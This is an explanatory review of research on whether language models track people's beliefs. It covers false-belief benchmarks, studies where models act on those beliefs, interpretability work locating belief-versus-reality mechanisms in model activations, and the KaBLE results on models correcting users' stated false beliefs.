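*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,513 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, perception and more, based on 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology. Of the 22 models tested, the Llama 2 models of 2023 got about half right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80%. On many of the questions from task types used in older tests, the average model was right 90–100% of the time, so those questions no longer distinguish well between good models and better ones. Accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

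Models did far worse on questions about what another person perceives, with a median score of about 20%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so the lower score suggests that models were following a wrong rule. Models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have affected their scores. GPT-5.1 had also drafted many of the questions it later answered, which could have helped it even though people checked every one.

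Stories with two or three characters are also easier to follow than real conversations. A test called FANToM uses conversations that people leave and rejoin, which is closer to what an assistant faces when someone pastes in a long email thread from which one person was missing for a week. The test's strictest score gives credit for a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly. In the early-2025 results, GPT-4o did this for 11% of the conversations and o1-preview for 44%.

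### Stating a belief and using it

An assistant that describes someone's belief usually has to use it too. For example, Sam may want to know what Ruth will say at the meeting, or whether she was reasonable to oppose the cap.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote stories to test this step. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

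- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The test has 1,147 such stories, and three people independently checked each one. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might reveal that the question is about minds. Strong models answered the awareness question correctly more than 95% of the time. On the prediction question, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which the researchers added in a later version, scored at least 30% lower. Only o1-preview did reasonably well, scoring 84.1%.

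The fault is clearest in the smaller models. GPT-4o mini scored 93% on awareness, 41% on prediction and 22% on judgement. Each question had two options, so scores this far below half mean that the model usually predicted people would act on facts it had just said they didn't have, and tended to call Mary unreasonable for paying. An assistant with this fault could correctly tell Sam that Ruth has never seen the town's records, then draft her a speech that mentions a fall of a tenth.

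Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, also had a model choose actions. In their 200 simulations, one character makes a remark such as "Can you open the window?", and the model picks what the listener does next from four options. The window's handle is broken, and the researchers varied which of the two characters knew this. If only the listener knows, the sensible response is to tell the speaker that the window won't open. The model did poorly throughout, even when the researchers spelled out what each character knew about the other's knowledge. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that earlier successes may reflect shallow statistical patterns. They tested only GPT-4o mini, in November 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When both characters know that the handle is broken, the speaker might be asking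 whether the window opens anyway or hinting that somebody should fix it.

#### A game with teammates

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tests newer models with a text game in which characters come and go while objects move between containers. At the end of a turn, the game announces a question it will ask a teammate, such as what is in the bag. The model can give up half a point to tell the teammate something, or pass and lose nothing. A right answer from the teammate earns a point. The best move is therefore to speak up if the teammate has a false belief and to pass if the teammate's belief is already correct.

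When Ackerman asked six models directly what the teammate believed in the false-belief cases, they were right 99.7% of the time without any reasoning. But when the capable models had to choose an action straight away, in a mixture of true-belief and false-belief cases, they averaged 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 60%, while GPT-5.2-chat was the exception at 98%. The usual mistake was telling a teammate something the teammate already believed. When Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of who believed what, the average rose to 97%, so the models could apply the rules and payoffs. They had trouble working out the belief and acting on it in a single step. The best models were almost perfect when they could reason first.

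The study also contains some of the better evidence that models track beliefs. Among models that answered without reasoning, scores fell when a story included more changes in who knew what, but adding irrelevant events made no consistent difference. If the models were matching the surface of the story, both kinds of addition should have affected scores about equally. Ackerman also searched about 4.6 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of public training text for distinctive phrases from the game and found almost none, which makes it unlikely that models had seen it before. By contrast, an older model, GPT-4o mini, was right about the teammate's false belief only 16% of the time, and every wrong answer named what was really in the container, as a three-year-old's would.

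#### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual task, in which a model reads a story and says what Sally believes. The model instead receives a goal, such as getting Sally to believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't tell Sally anything. Six models attempted 600 of these tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each.

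GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human participants. Every model, like the people, did worse at producing false beliefs than true ones. The researchers also turned each task into ordinary questions about a finished story, to compare answering with acting on the same material. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% as questions but only 48% as actions, while GPT-5 passed 77% as questions and 80% as actions.

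GPT-5's results on individual tasks do not fit very well with the single general skill that its overall figures might suggest it used for both questions and actions. Of the 102 tasks it failed as questions, it succeeded at 74 as actions, so failing to answer about a situation was a poor guide to whether it could bring that situation about. GPT-5's success also depended more on the setting than people's did. Across five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception, its pass rate had a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people, although the logic of the tasks was the same in each.

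#### Opponents who adapt

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two games from economics to study mentalization, which means inferring what others believe and intend and acting on it. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the researchers ran the models between August and October 2025. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer and anticipated how its choices would affect the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less.

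All three models improved when the researchers made them predict the employer's next move before choosing their own, and GPT-4.1 caught up with human players. DeepSeek and Gemini earned more even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance, so part of the gain must have come from something other than predicting the employer correctly. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so a model might benefit just from becoming less predictable.

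The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and did better than the human players.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a February 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman, concludes that recent models solve many standard tests but remain brittle and struggle to turn an understanding of others into coherent action. It attributes this to the models' design and to their learning from text without living among people. Much of its evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5's results, and the near-perfect scores in Ackerman's game once models could reason, suggest that the gap between stating what someone believes and acting on that knowledge narrows as models improve. The gap has not closed in every setting, and the newest models in these studies date from early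 2026.

### What the tests measure

In 2020, the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two criteria for a proper test of theory of mind. Lombardi and Lenci apply them to language models, as does *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. *Non-merging* means that the test must require people to attribute a mental state that differs from their own, since otherwise they could answer by reporting their own. *Mentalizing* means that people should not be able to pass by any process simpler than attributing mental states.

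False-belief stories are designed to meet the non-merging criterion, which requires the test-taker to keep its own knowledge separate from a character's beliefs. This is difficult for language models because the prompt normally contains the whole story, including what each character missed, so they may wrongly attribute that knowledge to the character, an error known as the curse of knowledge.

Standard false-belief tests often fail to rule out processes simpler than working out what Sally thinks. A model can get the right answer in every standard story by naming the place where the object used to be. An audit of eight theory-of-mind datasets found shortcuts of this general kind in four. The remedy is to mix in stories in which the character's belief is true. A test made up only of those stories would violate non-merging, because a model could answer with the object's real location and ignore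 the character's belief. A good test therefore needs both sorts of story and a separate score for each, since an average can hide different kinds of error. On the reworded ToMi stories, o1-preview averaged 68% and GPT-4o 59.5%, but their errors ran in opposite directions.

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) object to this kind of test in general. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, responding sensibly to what they do. In people the two usually occur together, so a psychologist can test one and assume the other. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers assumed the same of machines without checking. They found that many open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but adapted to it badly, even when the partner followed an extremely simple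 strategy.

SimpleToM and Ackerman's game support the objection that describing a belief correctly is different from being able to use it, since in both a model could do the first and fail at the second. GPT-5's play against adaptive opponents shows that not all models fail this way. The objection also matters less when a user only wants to know what someone believes. If Sam asks an assistant what Ruth thinks, it only has to describe her belief correctly, which it could do even if it would be hopeless at playing rock-paper-scissors with her. The objection matters when he asks for more, such as help preparing for a debate with her. Games also measure planning and the handling of payoffs, so a poor score does not prove that the model misread anybody.

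Training experiments raise another doubt. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small models trained on theory-of-mind questions reached high accuracy while their written reasoning shrank until it had almost no substance. Models trained without having to reason step by step often did just as well. The researchers suggest that a model can pass these tests without simulating anyone's mind. That may be so, but written reasoning is poor evidence either way. Adults don't normally recite who saw what before saying where Sally will look, and a model may likewise carry out steps that never appear in its text.

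Kosinski argues that either the tests are valid and models that pass them have a theory of mind, or the tests are invalid and psychologists should stop relying on them with children. Ullman answers that one may accept the tests for people and still doubt them for machines, because an observer should also consider how the answer was likely produced. A language model has probably read thousands of versions of the story, unlike a four-year-old who passes.

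An assistant's users can ignore much of this dispute. They need its account of another person to be right, and to stay right when the wording changes, whatever process produces it. For them, Ullman's alterations matter less as evidence about machine minds than as a warning that answers may be unreliable. A model whose answer about Sam depends on a double space may also change its answer about Ruth when the question is rephrased.

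### From hidden objects to political opponents

If a model passes false-belief tests, including altered versions and stories in which the character's belief is true, it can work out a false belief when the text includes who saw what. Some real requests require this skill. For example, Sam might paste in an email thread in which Ruth was not copied on the message with the correct figure, and the assistant would have to work out what she probably still believes.

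Suppose a user asks an assistant what voters of the opposing party think about immigration. The prompt contains no record of what those voters have seen or heard, so the assistant has to supply their beliefs from what it learned in training, which includes plenty of text that their opponents wrote about them. False-belief tests don't measure whether the beliefs it supplies are accurate, so a model could score 100% on every test described here and still be badly wrong about what those voters want.

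Describing what a party's voters believe also takes a different form of answer from saying where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. The voters have many beliefs, hold them with different degrees of confidence and disagree among themselves, so a single sentence beginning "they believe" may be wrong about a large share of them. Much of what divides them from the other side is also about what matters most, such as whether lower rents are worth slower building. On those questions there is no fact to contrast with the belief, as there is with the chocolate's location. False-belief tests also seldom ask for reasons. Maxi's belief needs no explanation beyond the fact that he put the chocolate in the cupboard, but a description of a political opponent is not much use if it leaves out the reasons or invents them.

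In a false-belief test about moved chocolate, nobody has a stake in where the chocolate is. But someone asking about a party they dislike may welcome an unflattering account of it, and the assistant may tend to give one. The assistant may also tend to correct a false belief instead of stating it plainly, a separate problem that the KaBLE test measures.

The errors on true beliefs may matter most here. When o1-preview described characters who were right as mistaken, it behaved as though any story about a belief had to be about a false one. None of these studies tested whether models do the same with political opponents. If they do, an assistant would be most accurate when Ruth is wrong about permits and would make errors when she is right and Sam is wrong.

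## Where a language model keeps belief and reality apart

When Ruth is right about something, we can't tell from the answer alone whether an assistant reported her belief or just the fact. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They need an open-weight model to do this, and most of the work so far uses stories of only a few sentences.

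### Activations, heads and slices

For each token, or word piece, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Meta's Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, has 80 layers. The model computes activations afresh for every input, unlike its parameters, which are set during training. It uses the final list for the prompt's last token to determine the next token.

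Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. A head compares numbers at the current token with numbers at every earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens that match best. If a prompt ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", some heads have to copy the colour from the earlier sentence that mentioned it.

One can also treat a token's list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A low-rank subspace is a small set of directions in that space, often between one and eight. Researchers can move the point along only those directions, which changes a small part of what the model has computed. One subspace may encode the colour of the cup, and another may encode which character the sentence is about.

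### From reading beliefs to changing them

Early studies used linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to predict a label from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave false-belief stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters. They fitted one set of probes to predict what the main character believed and another to predict what an all-knowing reader would believe. The probes could predict the reader's belief from many attention heads, and both beliefs from some. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports the same kind of heads in a model that takes video as well as text.

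A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its answers change. Zhu and colleagues pushed activations along the directions their probes had found, a method called steering. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this changed the models' scores even on tasks the probes had not been fitted to.

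Steering is imprecise, though. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), it raised accuracy on 1,000 false-belief stories from 32.5% to 46.7%. It corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. It also strengthened activity that the researchers associate with perceiving emotion, so it changed more than the belief in question.

Steering a model in a random direction can change many of its answers. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) built a steering direction by hand that flipped a small model's answer 48% of the time. Random directions of the same length flipped it between 16% and 58% of the time. A steering study that compares its direction with only one random direction can therefore easily mislead. This does not overturn the earlier result from Zhu and colleagues, who used a different model and task.

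Swapping activations is more precise. Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue". Researchers run it again on a text in which the cup is red, then copy one slice of activations from the red run into the same position in the blue run, leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer becomes "red", the slice controls the colour in the answer and is not merely correlated with it. Researchers also swap random slices of the same size to see how often the answer changes by chance.

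### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to trace how Llama-3-70B answers questions about what characters believe. A swap needs pairs of stories that differ in only one respect, so they wrote a set of stories called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If someone asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, the right answer is "beer". If they ask what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", because he didn't see Carla fill it.

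The model makes two copies of the same label. It stores one with a piece of information and the other elsewhere, then retrieves the information by matching the two, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a ticket.

1. **Labelling by order.** The model labels Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get the labels for second. The labels for characters and objects show up at their own tokens in layers 20–34.
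2. **Binding.** Copies of Bob's label and the bottle's label move to the token "beer", where they sit beside the label "first drink". This happens in layers 33–38.
3. **Finding the right drink.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their labels also travel to the last token of the prompt. There, attention matches them with the copies at "beer" and brings back the label "first drink".
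4. **Fetching the word.** In layers 52–56, the model uses the label "first drink" to find the token it belongs to, and copies the word "beer" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call the third step the binding lookback and the fourth the answer lookback. The best evidence for them comes from swapping activations between two stories. The right answer was coffee, the second drink, in one story and tea, the first drink, in the other. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did the same between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. So at that stage the last token held only the label "first drink", which the model then used to look up the matching drink in the coffee story.

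Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the right answer about her cup from "unknown" to "coffee". The model handles this with a further lookback. It forms a label at the sentence about observing, and a copy of the label reaches the question. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations of both the sentence and the question changes the answer, but replacing only one has no effect because the two copies no longer match. The researchers could not establish what this lookback retrieves. Their evidence suggests it is Carla's order label, which would let the model look up what she did and add it to what Bob knows.

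The team found the same steps in Qwen2.5-14B and in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. They analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, 80 pairs per experiment, so the findings describe only how the models succeed. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models could consistently solve the stories in which characters observe each other.

A more serious limitation is that the CausalToM stories contain no false beliefs. Each container is filled once, by one person, so a character either knows what is inside or has no view. Prakash and colleagues also ran part of their analysis on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs. They saw similar stages there, but in different subspaces.

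### One store and a separate switch

In the main test of *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han gave models texts in which a belief conflicted with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers randomised the order of the two statements, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour it had seen. Copying one of the two colours at random would give the right answer only half the time. The researchers ran the main swaps on three model families, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

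The researchers first trained a subspace to control the answer about Anna's belief, searching for the few directions that, when swapped, most reliably replace "blue" with the colour from the other text. They then applied the same subspace, unchanged, to the question about the real cup, and it controlled that answer 89–95% as strongly as the answer it was trained on. The subspace seems to be a general store for a colour, which they call a value slot, and it does not mark the colour as believed or real.

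In one of the Qwen models, a probe at the same token always identified correctly whether a colour came from the statement about Anna or the statement about reality. The information is present at that token, but not in the slice that controls the answer. Researchers who had used only a probe might have concluded that the model separates belief from fact at this token.

The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question, in a slice of its activations that the researchers call a router. To show that the router acts as a switch, they replaced it with the same slice from a text about a different object in a different colour. In every case, a slice from a text about a belief made the model give the colour Anna believed the object to be, and a slice from a text about reality made it give the real colour. If the slice had carried a colour, the model would have answered with the other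 text's colour, but it never did. The switches for belief and reality are also largely separate. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect, just under the 30% limit that the researchers had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo-2 models.

#### Stated and inferred beliefs

Often the text doesn't state a belief, and the model has to infer it. In another set of items, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol thinks the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each on the other kind. In base models, which have only been trained to predict the next word, each subspace kept between 0.74 and 0.97 of its control when tested this way. In one Qwen model further trained as an assistant, the subspace for stated beliefs kept only 0.47 of its control over inferred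 ones.

Stated and inferred beliefs therefore seem to end up in much the same store, although they get there differently. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the inferred belief changed about 99% of the time. Adding a sentence about who saw what almost never affected a stated belief. Steele and colleagues suggest that lookbacks compute the inferred belief and write it into the slot. That would connect the two accounts, but they did not trace the heads involved.

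Three models with about 3 billion parameters either failed the items about Carol or gave answers that depended on the order of events, while three with 7 billion passed regardless of order. Prompting may explain part of this difference, since a 3-billion-parameter model got 87% right regardless of order after four worked examples. Similar examples did not teach it to keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact, so that ability seems to need a larger model.

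#### Paintings, memories and rules

In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that the switch also works for contexts other than belief. A subspace trained to control one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also largely controlled others, including paintings, past events and beliefs. A model may thus treat "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it treats "in the painting, the cup is blue".

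They also found that a model can use partly separate subspaces to report a fact and to act on it. This may be relevant to why models can state a belief correctly and then fail to use it. In the test, a model read a cup's colour and applied a rule that sent blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who got the cup. Intervening on another always changed who got the cup but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in a second model. If the same holds for beliefs, correcting what an assistant says about Ruth's view would not necessarily correct the advice it bases on that view.

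#### Is the slice really the model's own?

Training can find a slice that changes the answer even though the model never normally uses it. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow a complicated enough mapping. To guard against this, Steele and colleagues used only straight directions and subtracted the effect of random slices. They also removed the switch without replacing it. In OLMo-2, accuracy on the belief question fell from 96% to zero, and the answers moved toward the real colour. Removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the switch, though it covers only two models.

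Inserting the belief switch into a question that was already about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer. The test items also come from a handful of templates with short names and a few colours, and each swap experiment used fewer than 100 items.

### Heads that report a belief and heads that keep to the facts

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for individual attention heads that matter for belief. People set the goals, and an AI agent system designed and ran the experiments. The main subject was Pythia-1B, a small research model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. In a typical prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, when in fact it was in New Jersey. The model then completes either "James thinks the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in".

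Switching off one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on the question about James from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the question about reality stayed at 71%. Switching off three later heads cut accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about James to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. Wang and colleagues conclude that some heads steer the answer toward what the person described believes, that others steer it toward the facts, and that the two groups compete. They found similar heads in OLMo and small Qwen2.5 models, although in larger models steering toward the facts was spread over many more heads.

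A simpler explanation is that the head in layer 4 copies the place just mentioned. Los Angeles is the only candidate city in the prompt, so copying it would give the correct answer about James without representing his belief. In a test of second-order beliefs by Steele and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 94% when the text contained one colour to 28% when it contained two. Pythia-1B was also already good at the question about James after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, which would fit a simple operation like copying. A prompt that mentioned both cities would help show whether the head is copying.

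Wang and colleagues also used the heads to correct answers. A small probe classified each question as being about James or about reality, and the program then amplified the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Telling the model in the prompt which kind of answer to give added at most 3.1 points. The gains from amplification shrank as the models grew, so it is hard to say whether the method would help a modern assistant.

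### Catching a report that has slipped

Suppose Sam pastes in Ruth's email and the town's records and asks what Ruth thinks happened to permits. The assistant answers that she thinks they fell by a tenth, but that figure comes from the records, not her email. Removing the belief switch from OLMo-2 produced the same kind of error. A developer could in principle monitor the switch as the assistant writes and flag an answer when Sam asked about Ruth's belief but the model selected the facts. This could catch the error even when Ruth's belief is true, in which case the answer is correct and nobody could detect the error from the text.

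Another check is to find which passage an answer depends on. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two larger open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on questions such as what Amy thinks Ben believes. Most of the wrong answers to questions of this form gave Ben's own belief. The researchers blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. Among wrong answers that would have been right for a simpler question, with fewer people in the chain, 81% for Gemma and 90% for Qwen depended most on the paragraph that settled the simpler question. Hiding the paragraph that should have settled the real question made almost no difference.

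You et al. wrote their stories to a plan, so they knew in advance which paragraph mattered. None of these studies tested a monitor on an assistant's ordinary prose. The answers in them are mostly a word or two long, whereas a real report can switch between what someone believes and what is true in the middle of a sentence, as in "Ruth is worried because permits fell by a tenth". The probe in *Mechanist* comes closest to a working tool, but it identifies what kind of question someone has asked, and would give the same result whether or not the answer confused belief with reality.

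A monitor fitted to stories about cups might also fail on emails about housing. Prakash and colleagues found the same labels in different subspaces when they moved from one set of stories to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues in which the representation of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while the representation of the all-knowing reader's view stayed fairly stable. If that holds for newer models, the signal would be least reliable for other people's beliefs, which are what a monitor most needs to read.

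Even a reliable monitor would show only whose view the model selected. In nearly all these experiments, the text supplied the belief or the evidence for it, so the researchers knew what the model should have stored. A question about what the other party's voters believe includes neither the belief nor evidence for it, so the monitor could not show whether the stored belief was accurate.

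## Stating a belief that the assistant takes to be false

Sometimes a person has already told the assistant what they believe, so it has nothing to infer. If Ruth tells an assistant that permits fell by half and later asks it what she thinks happened to permits, it only has to repeat her view. Many language models fail to do this when they take the view to be false.

### The KaBLE test

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation. They started with 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, such as history, medicine and mathematics. Half were true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing details. They put each sentence, *p*, into 13 forms of question, which makes 13,000 questions:

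- Four forms ask whether *p* is true, either with no lead-in or after the user has said "*p*", "I know that *p*" or "I believe that *p*".
- Six ask about a belief that the prompt has just stated. The simplest is "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" Others put James or Mary in place of "I", add a second person who doesn't believe *p*, or ask "Do I *really* believe that *p*?"
- Three concern nested knowledge, as in "James knows that Mary knows that *p*."

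The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer to "Do I believe that *p*?" is "yes", whether or not *p* is true.

The final paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the speaker's true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs but only 14.4% of the false ones. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were on average 38.6% less likely.

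The models did much better when the belief was somebody else's. The newer models confirmed 95% of the false beliefs that the prompt attributed to James or Mary, compared with 62.6% of those the speaker claimed to hold. For third-person beliefs, the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate when the belief was false than when it was true, while the older models were 15.5% less accurate.

People often quote different figures from the 2024 preprint, which tested a different group of 15 models. Those models showed the same pattern, with accuracy on false beliefs averaging 54.4% in the first person and 80.7% in the third.

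Adding "really" to the question lowered the scores. Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, even though the answer key for this form of the question accepts "undeterminable" as well as "yes". Dolan takes this as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But "Do I really believe that?" often expresses second thoughts in ordinary English, so the model may have responded too strongly to a real hint of doubt.

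#### What the models made of "know"

If *p* is false, nobody knows that *p*, since "know" is factive. Suzgun and colleagues therefore assign no correct answer to "I know that *p*. Is it true that *p*?" when *p* is false. When *p* was true, the models tested in the preprint did better with a cue such as "I know" (92.1%) than without one (85.7%). The researchers see this as over-reliance on wording, but it isn't clearly a mistake, because a speaker's "I know" is usually some evidence for what follows.

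When a speaker claimed to know something false, the models in the published study rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. They checked whether the sentence was true, or rejected it without mentioning the verb "know". Many also struggled with nested knowledge, although Gemini 2 Flash did well. If James knows that Mary knows *p*, then Mary knows *p*, and so *p* is true. Whether James knows *p* depends on whether he draws that conclusion, and the answer key accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable". Models that answered correctly sometimes reasoned from the rule that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

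An assistant has the same problem if Ruth writes "I know permits fell by half" in an email. It can write "Ruth is sure that permits fell by half", which conveys her confidence without endorsing the figure.

### Scores of newer models

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeats the first-person questions with ten open-weight models. The Qwen 3.5 models date from 2026 and the others from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of beliefs each model confirmed. For the last column, Nguyen and Salim added to the prompt that the model's job was not fact-checking.

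| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |

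Newer models are not reliably better at this. Three of the four Qwen models rejected about two-thirds of the false beliefs, while the best of the older models accepted nearly all of them. Larger models do better within a family, although the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, did no better than the 9-billion-parameter one.

Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed models that most people use, such as GPT and Claude. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports 2026 scores for these models on a different belief test, which asks about the same character in several ways and gives credit only if every answer is right. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people and 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60. So closed models have become much better at following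 what characters believe, but a model could do this perfectly and still refuse to confirm that a user holds a mistaken belief.

### Missing the belief or correcting it

A model that answers "no" may have failed to register what the speaker believes, or it may have registered the belief and used its answer to correct the speaker. These explanations call for different remedies and make different predictions.

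If models fail to register false beliefs, they should fail no matter who holds the belief, and telling them not to check facts should make little difference. If they are correcting the speaker, they should do better when the belief belongs to someone outside the conversation and when the prompt tells them not to check facts. When the speaker *doubts* something, they should also fail on true sentences rather than false ones, because a speaker who doubts a true sentence is wrong.

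Most of the evidence supports the explanation that the models are trying to correct the user. The newer models in the published study confirmed that James or Mary held a false belief 95% of the time, so they could distinguish what someone believes from what is true. The first-person questions differ only in that the user holds the belief, and the model can correct the user but not James or Mary.

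Nguyen and Salim also used the form "I seriously doubt that *p*. Do I seriously doubt that *p*?" Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 69.1% when *p* was false and 54.4% when it was true. Merely losing track of the speaker's attitude would not explain the lower accuracy on true sentences, but judging whether the speaker was right to doubt *p* would.

The models' written reasoning is also consistent with this. In about 43% of a sample of 9,000 answers, the model checked whether *p* was true and used the result to decide. On false claims, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. In one case, the speaker believed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to win the Holy Land back from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question "asks if the statement within it is true", corrected the pope and the religion, and answered "no".

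Those figures show only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the instructions. For four ordinary expressions of belief ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the model not to fact-check, and fell to 37.2% when they told it to. Both instructions also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief, so the reminder alone can't explain the rise.

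In a further experiment, Nguyen and Salim reduced each model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%, and its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell only slightly, from 83% to 80%. None of the other nine models improved by more than about one percentage point, and one got worse. This is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that attention to the claim caused some of Llama 3.1 8B's errors.

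The models' tendency to correct the speaker may not explain all of their errors. Even with fact-checking forbidden, they confirmed 94.5% of true beliefs but only 80.7% of false ones. Llama 3.2 3B confirmed fewer than half of the speaker's *true* beliefs, so it seems to have had trouble with the question itself. Nguyen and Salim also call the fault "task confusion", meaning that the model takes the question to be whether *p* is true. Their experiments do not clearly separate this from understanding the question and choosing to correct the speaker. One could test for the difference by asking the model, after it has answered "no", which question it was answering, or by looking for a representation of the speaker's belief in its activations.

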